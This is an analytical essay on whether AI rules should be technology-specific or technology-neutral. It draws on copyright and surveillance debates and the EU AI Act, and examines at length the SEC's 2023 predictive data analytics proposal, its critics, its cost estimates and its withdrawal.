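# Technology-specific and technology-neutral rules for AI: the evidence from failed and withdrawn rulemakings

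## What makes a rule technology-specific or technology-neutral, and what is each good for?

A technology-specific rule imposes duties because somebody uses a named or described technology. Examples are the requirement for a licence to run a nuclear reactor and a city's ban on facial recognition by its police. A technology-neutral rule imposes duties because of what somebody does, what a product is for or what harm follows, whatever technology is used. Fraud law is the usual example, since it covers a lie whether it is told in a letter or on a website. The European Union wrote neutrality into its telecommunications law in 2002, and lawyers have long argued over the principle in copyright and privacy. Artificial intelligence (AI) has revived the argument, because some people think existing law already covers most of what can go wrong with AI, and others think some of its dangers need rules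 of their own.

US agencies have several times proposed or adopted rules about algorithms and AI and then withdrawn, dropped, repealed or narrowed them. To use these episodes as evidence about whether technology-specific or technology-neutral rules last, a reader needs to know which kind of rule failed and why.

### Three things "specific" can mean

Suppose a legislature hears that shops' chatbots are telling customers false things about refunds. It could forbid all firms to mislead their customers, without mentioning chatbots, or it could require every firm that uses a chatbot to test it monthly and keep the results. Most people would rightly call the ban technology-neutral and the testing duty technology-specific, but the testing duty combines three choices that a drafter can make separately.

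A rule's trigger is the fact that brings a person or product under it. For a chatbot rule, the trigger is the use of a chatbot. The rule's definition of "chatbot" could cover only software that writes replies with a large language model, or it could cover any automated means of communicating with customers, including phone menus, out-of-office emails and arguably printed receipts. Definitional breadth is how much a definition covers beyond the things that prompted the rule. A prescriptive rule lists the steps a firm must take, such as running a particular test every month, while a principles-based rule states the required result and leaves the steps to the firm.

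| Wording of the rule | Trigger | Definition | Required steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| No firm may mislead its customers | Conduct | None needed | Left to the firm |
| A firm that answers customers with a large language model must run a set monthly test | Technology | Narrow | Fixed |
| A firm that uses any automated means to communicate with customers must run a set monthly test | Technology | Nearly universal | Fixed |
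| A firm that answers customers with a large language model must make sure the answers do not mislead | Technology | Narrow | Left to the firm |

The rule about "any automated means" applies when a business uses a certain kind of technology, so people will classify it as technology-specific, yet it covers almost every business. It has the drawback of a specific rule, a fixed procedure tied to a kind of tool, but little of the benefit of narrow targeting.

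Colorado came close to this. Its AI law, which the governor signed in 2024, defined an AI system as a machine-based system that "infers from the inputs the system receives how to generate outputs" able to influence physical or virtual surroundings. The American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, published a short polemic on the subject, AEI's *As Congress Releases the AI Regulatory Hounds, A Reminder* (2025), which challenges the reader to exclude an ordinary light switch from those words. I

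n fairness to the drafters, a switch infers nothing in any ordinary sense. But then the word "infers" carries the whole load, and a spreadsheet that ranks job applicants by a formula fitted to last year's hires is a much harder case than a switch.

The Colorado duties also had a second condition. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a research organisation, points out in its 2025 comments to the White House that they applied only to "high-risk" systems, meaning those that make or substantially shape decisions about jobs, credit, housing and similar matters. The duties therefore covered much less than the law's definition of AI did, and anyone measuring a rule's breadth has to read both the definition and the conditions attached to it.

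Required steps can tie a rule to a technology even when nobody meant them to. The federal standard for car brakes requires a foot control because the regulators who wrote it assumed a human driver. According to ICLE, General Motors asked in January 2018 for exemptions for a self-driving design, the safety agency spent 15 months on the petition before seeking public comment, and the company withdrew it in 2020, before the agency had made a decision.

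### How a US rule is made and unmade

Congress gives an agency power over a subject by statute, and the agency fills in the details by rule. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 sets the default procedure, called notice and comment. The agency publishes a proposed rule in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, with its reasons and usually an estimate of costs. Anyone may then submit comments, usually within 30 to 60 days. These comments and records of meetings make up the comment file, and the agency must answer its significant points when it adopts a final rule.

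The final text of a rule may differ from the proposal as long as it is what courts call a "logical outgrowth" of the proposal. To go further, the agency must publish a new proposal and take comments again. An agency told that its definition is too broad can narrow it and continue, so when a broad proposal fails, someone has also decided not to fix it.

The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, part of the White House budget office, also reviews an agency's significant draft rules, once before the agency proposes them and again before it adopts them, and can send them back. Independent commissions such as the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, were exempt from this review until February 2025, when President Trump ordered them to submit their significant drafts as well.

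A final rule normally takes effect at least 30 days after publication. An agency with good cause to act quickly can issue an interim final rule, which takes effect before the agency has considered public comments. Congress can later annul a rule by passing a joint resolution, which the president must sign unless Congress overrides a veto. A court can also strike down a rule because the agency reasoned badly or because the statute didn't give it the power to issue the rule. Since a 2024 Supreme Court decision, judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute.

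Repealing an adopted rule (rescission) is harder than formally abandoning a proposed one (withdrawal). Withdrawal takes little more than a notice in the Federal Register, while rescission generally requires its own round of notice and comment and an explanation of why the agency changed its position. A new administration can therefore withdraw its predecessor's unfinished proposals in a day, but may need many months to rescind finished rules.

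### The case for neutral rules

A technology-neutral rule treats old and new methods alike. If a bank may not refuse a loan because of an applicant's race, for example, that should hold whether a clerk or a model makes the decision. Neutral rules also don't require regulators to predict which design will succeed, and they should last longer because they don't list technologies that could become outdated.

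A technology-neutral rule is also harder to dodge. *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (Wang and Barocas, 2025) illustrates this with European law on genetically modified crops, which targeted crops altered by recombinant DNA technology. Seed producers obeyed the text but defeated its purpose by switching to chemicals and radiation, which cause random mutations that can produce equally saleable traits and may carry equal or greater risks. Developers could dodge an AI rule written around one architecture or training method in the same way, and software is easier to redesign than crops.

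Much of the debate overlooks Wang and Barocas's point that sharp lines cause rules to catch harmless things and miss harmful ones, and that technology-neutral rules can draw sharp lines too, as a speed limit does. Technology-specific rules tend to have more of them because technical specifications are written as numbers. Some of the criticism aimed at technology-specific rules should therefore be aimed at prescriptive rules instead.

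### The case against

Technology-neutral rules have been tested longest in copyright. The US Copyright Act of 1976 is about as neutral as a statute can be, since it protects works fixed in any medium "now known or later developed". Brad Greenberg's *Rethinking Technology Neutrality* (2016) argued that the results have been poor. Linford's *Improving Technology Neutrality through Compulsory Licensing* (2016) summarized Greenberg's argument and then responded to it.

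Greenberg objects first that legislators who extend an old duty to every future technology cannot predict how burdensome it will be. Congress in 1976 could picture a better record press, but hardly the internet. Neutral wording also widens the law's "penumbra", the zone where nobody can tell whether it applies. The classic example is a sign that bans vehicles from a park without specifying whether ambulances or pushchairs count. Congress, believing that the statute needs no updating, leaves people to litigate the unclear cases for years. Judges then end up making distinctions based on technology anyway. Napster, Aimster and Grokster all let people get music without paying for it, yet courts found different grounds for liability because the systems differed in design. Finally, Greenberg thinks the neutrality is partly a pretence, since applying old duties to new businesses protects the incumbents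 whose methods shaped those duties.

His remedy was to list categories of technology in the statute, let an expert agency decide whether a new technology is equivalent to one of them, and require a compulsory licence fee for most of the rest. Linford agrees with much of his criticism but doubts the remedy. He argues that narrow categories would tie the law more closely to today's technology and replace one unclear boundary with many. He also denies that there is any pretence, since Congress chose to apply the same rights to new technology and was entitled to do so.

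Linford's argument about the remedy is stronger. It is also unclear how far Greenberg's first point applies outside copyright. In copyright, a surprising application of old law can bring an injunction that closes a business, whereas a firm that discovers that consumer-protection law applies to its chatbot usually faces something milder. Still, neutral rules leave many uncertain cases in every field, and this is hardest on those with the fewest lawyers. *Technology Neutrality in Internet, Telecoms and Data Protection Regulation* (2015) observes that a small company can easily follow an order to install a certain component but may have to guess what would satisfy a performance standard. Some neutral rules address this by naming examples of technology that will comply, without requiring any of them.

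Paul Ohm made a more political objection in the Texas Law Review's *Law at the Intersection of National Security, Privacy, and Technology* (2010). Writing about surveillance, he argued that specific laws have a democratic advantage because they go out of date and so bring the question back to the legislature. The main US statute on police access to electronic communications dates from 1986, and its drafters meant it to accommodate new technology. Brookings' *It's time for Congress to update a 40-year-old surveillance law* (2026) still finds parts of it decades out of date, and Cooper (2026), in *Harmonizing ECPA to Close Gaps and Increase Statutory Coherence*, wants neutral rules to close the gaps. This history is awkward for Ohm's argument, since obsolescence, a rule's loss of fit with its purpose because the technology has changed, may create pressure to legislate but evidently does not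 guarantee that anyone will.

Two older European papers are still useful for understanding the debate. Reed (2007), in *Taking Sides on Technology Neutrality*, finds that supporters of neutrality mean several different things by it, and questions whether it achieves what legislators want. Koops (2006), in *Should ICT Regulation Be Technology-Neutral?*, treats neutrality as a matter of degree. He argues that a statute should be abstract enough to last but specific enough that people know what the law requires. The right balance depends on the law's purpose, how fast the technology is changing and how urgently people need certainty. Koops recommends putting abstract principles in the statute and concrete rules beneath them, and reviewing both periodically.

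### The EU AI Act as a test

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, is technology-specific in one sense and technology-neutral in another. It applies to a particular technology, AI, across all sectors. *Bridging the Global Divide in AI Regulation* (Park 2023) calls this approach "horizontal" and contrasts it with the use-by-use approach of Britain and the United States. Yet the European Commission had grounds for presenting its 2021 draft as technology-neutral. The draft defined AI broadly enough to cover very different techniques, based the heaviest duties on use (hiring, education, policing), and left the technical detail to standards bodies.

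ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. A general-purpose model has no single intended use, so a law that sorted systems by use had no category for it. Legislators responded with duties on general-purpose models regardless of their use, and stricter duties on models above a compute threshold (a set number of training operations). France, Germany and Italy objected during the negotiations that this abandoned technology neutrality, since the Act was supposed to regulate applications.

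They were right about the departure, but it made the Act more future-proof, because without those provisions the law would have been out of date on the day it took effect. Here a specific provision widened the law's reach, although specific rules are usually expected to cover too little and neutral ones too much. A law's durability depends less on whether its rules are labelled specific or neutral than on whether the drafting lets it cover new systems as they arrive.

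Calling the Act "future-proof", however, means only that it covers new systems, not that its duties do any good or justify the burden they impose. The neutral parts also leave partly political decisions to private standards bodies, in which industry has great influence. These bodies decide much of what "accuracy" or "human oversight" will require in practice. The Commission can also raise or lower the compute threshold without a full new legislative process, which keeps the threshold current but sacrifices the parliamentary second look that Ohm valued.

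### Where the sides stood in 2025

In the autumn of 2025 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy asked the public which federal rules were holding AI back. TechNet, a network of technology chief executives, set out the industry's answer in a letter, *Regulatory Reform on Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It wants existing technology-neutral law to apply first, with AI-specific rules only where that law leaves a gap. It asks agencies to replace prescriptive rules with performance standards, so that a self-driving car would have to match or beat the safety record of human drivers but would not need a steering wheel. It also complains that federal agencies define AI differently, which makes companies document the same product several times.

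ICLE makes an economic argument that because nobody yet knows what a general-purpose technology will be used for, rules aimed at it will tend to prohibit good uses and miss bad ones. Waiting therefore has "option value", since the regulator can write a better rule once there is evidence. ICLE's model is the Commercial Space Launch Amendments Act of 2004, which delayed federal safety rules for people aboard private spacecraft, barring a serious accident, while operators told passengers the risks and obtained their consent. The analogy is weaker than ICLE makes it. Space passengers agreed to the danger, and the government kept its power to protect everyone on the ground. Many of the people an AI system might hurt are like those on the ground, third parties who haven't agreed to the risk.

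Others in this camp differ on how many exceptions to allow. AEI's article opposes any regulation of AI as such. A US Chamber of Commerce official, whose remarks appear in the Regulatory Studies Center's *AI Regulation* (2025), preferred existing law on fraud and discrimination but accepted new law for real gaps, citing deepfakes as an example.

Technology-neutral laws can be demanding, and supporters of neutrality sometimes object when they are. US credit law requires lenders to give specific reasons for refusing a loan, and in 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau told lenders that using a complicated algorithm did not excuse them. Neutral rules are meant to work this way, yet ICLE lists this one as a regulatory mismatch. TechNet and ICLE apply neutrality mainly to burdens, and also ask for AI-specific measures when these would help. Both want a federal override of state AI laws,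 and TechNet wants trial schemes with relaxed rules for AI products.

On the other side, some researchers and lawmakers see generative AI, which produces text, images and other content, as a new class of technology that needs its own statutes and perhaps its own agency. Wang and Barocas stop short of that and prefer rules about uses and consequences. They think this approach works well for predictive systems, which mostly help somebody make a decision and so raise similar concerns about fairness wherever they appear. But a generative model can write a children's story or a contract, and the features its uses share are mostly technical, such as the model's size or training compute. Rules based on those features end up broad and shallow.

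They would still allow technology-specific rules under three conditions: neutral law demonstrably cannot deal with the risk, the risk is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology, and the rule's benefits exceed its harms. Their leading candidate is a rule on help with building biological weapons. This is their real disagreement with ICLE. Waiting for evidence is a poor policy when the evidence would be a catastrophe, though it is sensible when mistakes are small and reversible. A regulator can also check whether a product meets a technical trigger before anyone releases it, whereas a law about harm usually applies only after harm has occurred.

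### Five explanations for a failed rule

When a rule about AI fails, people who favour neutral law tend to blame its drafting. They may say the definition was too broad, covering far more than the problem that prompted the rule and giving people unconnected with that problem a reason to oppose it. If that explanation is right, many commenters should have attacked the definition, and narrower rules on the same subject should have done better. They may instead blame the compliance burden, meaning the hours, money and product changes that the rule demands of those it covers. This is a separate explanation because even a narrow rule can be ruinously expensive, although a broad definition multiplies the burden. Or they may blame obsolescence, but a proposal that fails within a year or two has had little time to become outdated, unless its subject changes as fast as AI does.

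A rule may have failed or been withdrawn for reasons unrelated to its drafting. After a change of government, the new leadership may have dropped its predecessor's unfinished work. The best clue is whether the agency withdrew many unrelated proposals on the same day, because a flawed definition in one cannot explain the withdrawal of the rest. The agency may also have lacked legal authority, in which case a technology-neutral rule from the same agency could have failed just as easily.

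These causes also reinforce one another. A broad proposal draws more objections, takes longer to finish, and is more likely to be unfinished when an election comes. It is also more likely to exceed the agency's statutory authority. The causes are hardest to separate in the best-known case, the SEC's 2023 proposal on predictive data analytics.

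## What did the SEC propose on predictive data analytics, and what did commenters say?

In January 2021 small investors using trading apps drove up the share price of GameStop, a struggling video-game retailer. Congress held hearings, and some of the criticism was directed at the apps, which used game-like features and targeted advertising to attract customers and keep them trading. That August the SEC asked the public about "digital engagement practices", its term for features such as notifications, badges, leaderboards and on-screen celebrations. On 26 July 2023 the commissioners voted three to two to propose a rule, published in the Federal Register as *Conflicts of Interest Associated With the Use of Predictive Data Analytics* (2023). The SEC withdrew the proposal in June 2025, so it never took effect.

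The proposal covered broker-dealers, which buy and sell securities for customers, and investment advisers, which manage clients' money or advise them on it. Both have conflicts of interest that long predate computers. A broker who earns a commission on each trade earns more when customers trade more, and an adviser who takes a percentage of assets earns more when a client moves retirement savings into an account the adviser manages. The law often lets a firm keep such a conflict if it discloses the conflict and still serves the customer's interest. Under the proposal, a firm whose software put the firm's interest ahead of the investor's would have had to remove the conflict or cancel out its effect, even if it had disclosed the conflict.

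### Three definitions, each of them broad

The proposal defined "covered technology" as any "analytical, technological, or computational function", algorithm, model or similar method that "optimizes for, predicts, guides, forecasts, or directs investment-related behaviors or outcomes". The limits on this definition come almost entirely from the purpose clause, because the list of methods is broad enough to include basic arithmetic.

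The SEC meant its proposal to cover simple tools as well as sophisticated ones, including tools not yet invented. It had in mind machine learning, neural networks and large language models, but also lookup tables and correlation matrices (grids showing how closely sets of numbers move together). Its examples were software that picks research reports for customers based on their browsing history, a model that forecasts share returns, a spreadsheet that helps divide a client's money among types of asset, and an off-the-shelf language program that drafts advertisements. It excluded a web page that only shows a customer's balance and past returns, a model that predicts whether a customer would qualify for a credit card, and a chatbot that resets passwords.

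The proposed rule covered a technology only if a firm used it in an "investor interaction". This meant engaging or communicating with an investor, including by managing an account at the firm's discretion, giving information or soliciting business. A broker who read a program's output and passed it on in a face-to-face meeting would have been using the technology in an interaction, even if the investor never touched the software. The SEC exempted interactions that served solely to meet a legal duty or to provide clerical support. It applied "solely" strictly, so a chatbot that gave out branch opening hours and also discussed which fund to buy would have lost the exemption. Settling trades and routing orders would have fallen outside the rule because they do not involve communicating with an investor.

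The proposal defined "investor" differently for brokers and advisers. A broker's investors were people seeking services for personal, family or household purposes, while an adviser's were all its clients and everyone who put money into a fund it ran. The proposal therefore covered hedge funds and private equity funds, although the events behind it involved ordinary people using their phones. The SEC reasoned that a fund's adviser could use the same targeted advertising and algorithms, with the same dangers.

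Under the proposal, a "conflict of interest" existed whenever covered technology took into account any interest of the firm or its staff, however little weight that interest received. A model with thousands of inputs had a conflict if one of them was the firm's revenue. The SEC knew that this definition would cover harmless cases, but argued that a firm often cannot tell which of a thousand factors skews a result until it has looked. Firms would therefore have to examine everything that met the broad definition, but fix only what met a narrower test. This is a sensible way to look for conflicts, but firms would have to pay for the examination even if there was nothing to find.

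### Why the SEC would not settle for disclosure

Brokers and investment advisers already had to address conflicts of interest when the SEC made its proposal. Regulation Best Interest, which the SEC adopted in 2019, requires a broker who recommends an investment to a retail customer to act in that customer's best interest and to have policies for disclosing, reducing or removing conflicts. Advisers are fiduciaries, so they must not put their own interests ahead of the client's, and must either remove a conflict or explain it fully enough for the client to consent.

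The SEC thought disclosure would fail here for several reasons. Software may contact an investor many times and adapt to what it learns about her. A single notice at the start of the relationship would be too vague, and a notice with every message would be too much to read. Either notice would also have to describe data and algorithms that the firm itself might not understand. A biased recommendation from one broker harms that broker's customers, while the same bias in an app can quickly reach the whole customer base. Some prompts also work on habit and impulse, which extra information does little to counteract.

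The SEC cited some evidence that disclosure can backfire. In a 2004 experiment, staff of the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, tested the effect of telling mortgage customers how much their broker earned. The information led people to choose more expensive loans and turned them against loans from brokers, even when those were cheaper. But because the experiment tested disclosure of an ordinary conflict of interest, it is evidence against disclosure in general and gives no special reason to distrust disclosure where software is involved.

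Gary Gensler, then the SEC's chair, made the psychological argument with a story in his *Statement on Conflicts of Interest Related to Uses of Predictive Data Analytics*. His mother used to dress his identical twin in red and him in green, and he suspected he might now respond less favourably to green prompts. He asked whether a brokerage app that detected this and changed its colours for him would improve his investment decisions or the firm's revenue.

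Hester Peirce, one of the two commissioners who voted no, found this part of the proposal the most troubling. In her dissent, *Through the Looking Glass*, she accused the SEC of treating investors as helpless against psychological manipulation, when the disclosure system assumes they can think for themselves. She pointed to a footnote citing research that sex, age, height and parents' education predict people's attitudes to risk, and asked whether the SEC would next make investment decisions for people it judged incapable. She also asked why the SEC was singling out these technologies, since earlier ones had also helped firms expand quickly.

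The SEC's best answer to that last question is adaptation. A trading app that learns can detect when a user hesitates and adjust to her, unlike older ways of selling such as mass mailings. But the proposal also covered spreadsheets, which do not adapt in this way.

As evidence of real harm, the SEC cited its June 2022 settlement with Charles Schwab over a robo-adviser, a service that invests customers' money automatically. Schwab had marketed the portfolios as having no fee and being built with a "disciplined portfolio construction methodology". According to the SEC, Schwab had set the share of cash in advance, at levels that guaranteed revenue to an affiliate. The extra cash could reduce customers' returns when markets rose, and Schwab had not told them about the conflict of interest.

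The Schwab case supports the proposal less than it first appears. The SEC alleged that people had set the cash level in advance, not that a model had learned to favour the firm. The SEC also got its settlement under existing law, which fits Peirce's point that it could already pursue bad actors. The case does show a difference in remedy. The SEC had charged Schwab with a failure to disclose, so Schwab might have been able to keep the same portfolios by disclosing more. Under the proposal, Schwab would have had to examine the cash level and change it if that level put the affiliate's revenue ahead of customers' returns.

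### A spreadsheet and a trading app under the rule

An adviser at a small firm might keep a spreadsheet that uses past correlations between the business cycle and the returns on shares, bonds and cash to suggest how to divide a client's savings. The SEC gave almost the same example of a spreadsheet its proposal would cover. The adviser might then add a column that ranks a fund higher if the fund's sponsor shares revenue with her firm. Similarly, a brokerage that makes money on every trade might have a phone app that tries out different notifications on each customer and sends more of the ones that lead to trades.

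Both firms would have had to evaluate every actual or reasonably foreseeable use of their tools with investors to identify conflicts. The SEC expected somebody to read through the spreadsheet and check whether any factor favoured the firm, as the revenue-sharing column obviously does. The brokerage would have had more to do, and the SEC suggested that staff who understood both the code and the regulations might read the source code, documentation and data. The app's model could have a conflict even if it didn't explicitly include revenue, because it optimises for trades, trades bring revenue, and the SEC also counted indirect consideration of revenue.

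If a brokerage could not tell what its model was responding to, the SEC suggested building in "explainability" features that would provide reasons for the model's outputs. A firm that still could not identify the conflicts would probably have had to stop using the model with investors. The suggestion was optimistic, because those reasons may not match the computation that produced the output, and a small firm that licenses another company's language model cannot rebuild it. For licensed software, the SEC would have accepted a review of the vendor's documentation if the documentation was detailed enough and the firm also tested the software for anything it left out.

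Each firm would have had to **test** its tool before first use, before any material modification, and periodically afterwards at intervals it chose. Fixing a bug would not normally require a new test, but adding a new class of assets to the spreadsheet would. The adviser could test the spreadsheet as she read it, by setting the revenue-sharing column to zero and seeing whether the ranking changed. The brokerage could use A/B testing, which compares two runs that differ in one respect. It might have to repeat the tests often, because a model that keeps learning can drift from the behaviour its designers approved.

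Each firm would then have had to **determine** whether the conflict put its own interest ahead of the investor's. In the SEC's examples, an adviser's financial model could include the performance fee that the adviser stood to earn, as long as the client did at least as well as if the model had ignored the fee. If the model rejected investments with acceptable returns because the fee was too small, the adviser was putting itself first. By this test, the revenue-sharing column fails whenever it causes a fund to rank above one that is at least as good.

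The app is harder to judge, since some customers want prompts and some prompted trades turn out well. The SEC gave a more defensible example, a system that tells customers to "hold steady" in a volatile market, but only after they have withdrawn a certain amount from the firm. The timing reflects the firm's interest in revenue, yet the firm could reasonably conclude that the message mainly protects customers from panicking. A firm whose app is designed only to increase trading has no comparable justification. A firm that was unsure was generally supposed to treat the conflict as one it had to fix.

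**Eliminate or neutralize.** The adviser could delete the column. She could also keep it and give so much weight to cost and risk-adjusted returns that revenue sharing never decided the outcome, which would have much the same effect. The brokerage could switch off the notifications, or have the model aim at some measure of benefit to the customer. The SEC left the method to the firm and asked only that it act "promptly". That leaves the brokerage with a difficult engineering problem, because a trade shows up in the data within seconds, while the benefit of a good investment decision may take years to appear. The SEC made one commercial exception, which let a firm use the technology to persuade people to open an account, but not to steer them, for its own profit, into options trading or borrowing to invest.

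The proposal would have required brokers and advisers to have written policies on how they evaluated tools, judged conflicts and fixed them, with a written description of each tool's material features and a written review at least once a year. They would also have had to record every covered technology they used with investors, test results, the reasons for each determination, each fix, the disclosures they gave investors, and every time someone altered, overrode or disabled a tool. Advisers would have kept these records for five years and brokers for six.

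If the adviser had never added the revenue-sharing column, her spreadsheet would have no conflict to fix, but she would still have to evaluate it, test it, describe it and keep records about it. Mark Uyeda, the other dissenting commissioner, gave a similar example in his *Statement on the Proposals re: Conflicts of Interest*, predicting "countless hours" of documenting why a desktop calculator had no conflicts of interest.

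### What it would have cost

The SEC divided firms into those with simple covered technology, such as spreadsheets and basic algorithms, and those with complex technology, such as machine learning or very large data sets. Its estimates for finding and fixing conflicts were as follows.

| | Simple: at first | Simple: each year | Complex: at first | Complex: each year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluate and identify | 10 hours | 5 hours | 100 hours | 50 hours |
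| Determine | 5 hours | 2.5 hours | 50 hours | 25 hours |
| Eliminate or neutralize | 10 hours | 5 hours | 200 hours | 100 hours |
| Total per firm | 25 hours, $11,150 | 12.5 hours, $5,575 | 350 hours, $156,100 | 175 hours, $78,050 |
| All firms | $180.4 million | $90.2 million | $280.7 million | $140.3 million |

The total cost comes to about $461 million initially and $231 million a year. These totals are based on 16,182 simple firms and 1,798 complex ones. A note to the same table gives 17,719 simple firms, which would add about $17 million to the initial cost. The higher count seems to include all 15,402 investment advisers, even the tenth that the SEC had classed as complex.

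Peirce found the hours hard to reconcile with the process the SEC described, and asked the staff what a simple firm would look like and what it would do in its 25 hours. Her doubt seems justified, because the estimate covers a whole firm while the duties apply to each tool. An advisory firm with 50 spreadsheets would have half an hour to check each one and fix any problems it found. A broader definition gives each firm more tools to check, which makes a fixed number of hours less believable.

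The 25 hours also leave out most of the paperwork. The SEC separately estimated that a firm would spend $14,610 a year on policies and procedures, $18,955 on written descriptions of the technology, $2,230 on the annual review and $7,622 on record-keeping. That is about $43,400 a year, nearly eight times what a simple firm would spend each year on the conflicts. The comparison is rough because the economic analysis does not split these costs by type of technology. It still suggests that a firm with harmless spreadsheets would have spent most of its compliance money on paperwork to show they were harmless.

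The SEC acknowledged indirect costs: firms might pass the expense on to investors, update their software less often, or give up a useful tool because they had no affordable way to show that it was free of conflicts. It also wrote that the rule "could" act as a barrier to entry and make it harder for small firms to compete. Peirce asked why the SEC had not written "would". The SEC's partial answer was that small firms could buy compliant software from outside vendors, and that competition among vendors might lower the price. This would work better for standard apps than for spreadsheets built in-house.

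### What commenters had asked for

The SEC's 2021 request for comment drew over 2,300 responses, many of them on a short form for individual investors. These responses are separate from the comments on the 2023 proposal, but they show what each group wanted before the SEC had settled on the rule's wording. The SEC used them in designing the rule.

Many individual investors complained about the apps. One, a professional game designer, wrote that they had drawn him into day trading, and that some of his friends now talked more like gamblers than investors. Law school clinics that represent small investors made similar points. Pace University's clinic argued that push notifications lead people to check their portfolios and trade more than is good for them, and many people in its survey thought such features had influenced their decisions. The University of Miami's clinic wanted brokers to warn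 customers when the firm was likely to act against their positions. The SEC listed Better Markets, which campaigns for tighter financial regulation, and an association of lawyers for investors among those asking it to extend existing rules to these practices, write new ones, or both. It also included two firms from the industry, Fidelity and Morningstar, in that group.

The main trade associations for brokers and for advisers generally opposed new rules or even new guidance. Robinhood, the trading app at the centre of the GameStop affair, also opposed them, arguing that conflicts of interest are nothing new and that investors can deal with them if firms disclose them properly. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, thought existing rules were sufficient.

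Several commenters asked for technology neutrality but meant different things by it. Wealthfront, a robo-adviser, wanted technology-neutral regulation and said the existing rules were adequate, so for Wealthfront neutrality meant no new rule. Morgan Stanley said that if the SEC did act, it should make "principles-based, technology neutral adjustments" to its existing rules. The association of state securities regulators wanted guidance on when a digital prompt counts as a recommendation. It suggested that the guidance focus on how technologies affect investors' behaviour in general, because any list of particular practices would soon go out of date. That approach would have produced a demanding rule that did not need to define technology.

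The SEC tried to satisfy the demand for neutrality by defining technology very broadly. The leading trade associations asked the SEC to withdraw the proposal, while investor advocates such as Better Markets supported it. These positions were largely predictable from the 2021 letters.

### The objections, and how good the replies were

Uyeda called the proposal "breathtakingly broad". He had warned earlier in 2023 that a rule specific to today's technology will be out of date tomorrow, but he thought this one made the opposite mistake and covered nearly everything. He argued that the text might apply to a pocket calculator or even an abacus, because a tool only had to be analytical, technological or computational.

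The SEC had tried to answer this kind of complaint in advance. It said that the purpose clause excluded tools that merely inform, that firms with simple tools could take simple steps, and that a broad definition would keep the rule effective as technology changed. But the rule would still cover a calculator that a broker uses to forecast a customer's retirement savings, because the calculator is guiding an investment decision. The firm would still have to carry out and record the "simple steps".

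The SEC raised narrower versions of the rule in the proposing release itself, which contained more than a hundred numbered questions. It asked whether it should limit the definition to predictive data analytics or AI, to tools that produce advice or recommendations, or to tools that investors use directly. It also considered exempting models trained on huge general data sets, such as all the books in English, if the firm had no reason to think that the data favoured it. This exemption would have made it much easier for firms to use a general-purpose chatbot, but the SEC worried that they would avoid testing so as not to learn anything that would make them lose the exemption.

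Uyeda thought that asking about narrower wording did not solve the problem, because a passing question in a proposal was not fair notice under the logical-outgrowth test. He saw a pattern in which the SEC proposed something outlandish, commenters spent their effort attacking it, and the SEC then adopted a different rule whose details the public had never seen. If he was right about notice, the SEC would have needed a new proposal to make large cuts.

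Both dissenters also thought that the rule duplicated existing law. Gensler replied that existing duties apply when a firm gives advice or makes a recommendation, and that a prompt may be neither. He had a strong point about brokers, because Regulation Best Interest applies only when there is a recommendation. Robinhood had stressed in 2021 that the regulation did not cover its business, in which customers choose their own trades. The gap in existing law is much smaller for advisers, who already owe their clients a fiduciary duty. The proposal would have added specific steps and removed the option of relying on disclosure.

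Uyeda concluded that if the gap lay in brokers' interactions that are not recommendations, the SEC should have confined the rule to those. The SEC had considered a similar version, covering only brokers' use of covered technology where no recommendation was involved. It objected that advice and recommendations would then escape the new testing duties. It also said it would be strange for a broker to face more detailed rules for sending a prompt than for making a recommendation. But that mismatch comes from the detailed process in the proposed rule, and the SEC could have avoided it by applying the existing best-interest standard to prompts, whatever technology delivered them.

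Peirce suspected that the SEC was trying to do this indirectly, and asked whether it had the authority to regulate brokers' interactions beyond recommendations. The SEC relied on the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which lets it prohibit or restrict "certain sales practices, conflicts of interest, and compensation schemes" of brokers and advisers when it finds them contrary to the public interest and the protection of investors. The SEC had a reasonable argument, because the provision covers brokers and is not limited to recommendations, but a federal appeals court later interpreted that authority narrowly in a case about private funds.

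### Was the proposal technology-neutral?

The SEC wrote that the proposal was "intended to be technology neutral" and that the agency was not trying to decide which technologies firms should use. Peirce answered that putting certain technologies through "a uniquely onerous review" is not neutral. She thought the real aim was to ban technologies the SEC disliked, and noted that the agency had admitted some firms might give up automated advice because of the cost.

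Peirce was right that the proposal was a technology-specific rule, because the use of technology triggered its duties. The SEC was also right that it did not favour one tool over another. A neural network and a lookup table came under the same duties if they did the same job, so Gensler's phrase "regardless of the technology used" was accurate in that sense. But a broker might recommend a fund because its sponsor shares revenue with his firm. If he relies on his own judgment, Regulation Best Interest applies, and it lets firms deal with many conflicts by disclosing or reducing them. If a spreadsheet gave him the idea, he would have had to meet the new duties as well, although the customer, the fund and the conflict are the same.

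In one of her questions to the staff, she also allowed that the rule might be neutral after all, because its definition was so broad. But a definition that broad has the same drawback as the imagined rule on "any automated means" of communicating with customers, since it extends a special procedure to people who pose none of the danger that justified it. The SEC's reasons for going beyond disclosure were the technology's speed, opacity and ability to learn from each customer. These are good reasons to regulate the trading app closely, but they seem to have little to do with an adviser who can read every formula in her spreadsheet and uses it for one client at a time.

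## Why was the SEC proposal withdrawn, and how much can a withdrawal show?

William Birdthistle ran the SEC's investment management division and helped draft the proposal. In September 2023, about two months after the vote, he told a congressional hearing that the breadth of the definition worried him too, and he invited people to suggest alternatives. The SEC never published a narrower version and withdrew the original in June 2025.

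Under Gensler, the three commissioners who had voted for the SEC proposal kept their majority for almost 18 months but did not adopt it. A new majority then withdrew it. The proposal's broad definition of technology explains a good part of the delay, but much less of the withdrawal.

### Eighteen months with a majority

In March 2024, the day before he left the SEC, Birdthistle told a conference of investment advisers that he did not expect the agency to abandon the project. The advisers' trade association had asked for complete withdrawal. According to PLANADVISER's *SEC Unlikely to Abandon Predictive Analytics Proposal, Says Outgoing Division Director* (2024), Birdthistle had made concessions on the definition but would not accept that disclosure was enough.

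On May 16, Gensler said he had asked staff to consider seeking comment on a modified proposal. Mulholland (2024), in *SEC Considering Modified Version of Much Maligned Predictive Data Analytics Proposal*, reports that he explained a week later that "the substance" of the comment letters had persuaded him, rather than their number or who had sent them. He still defended the core of the rule and added that he was only one of five votes.

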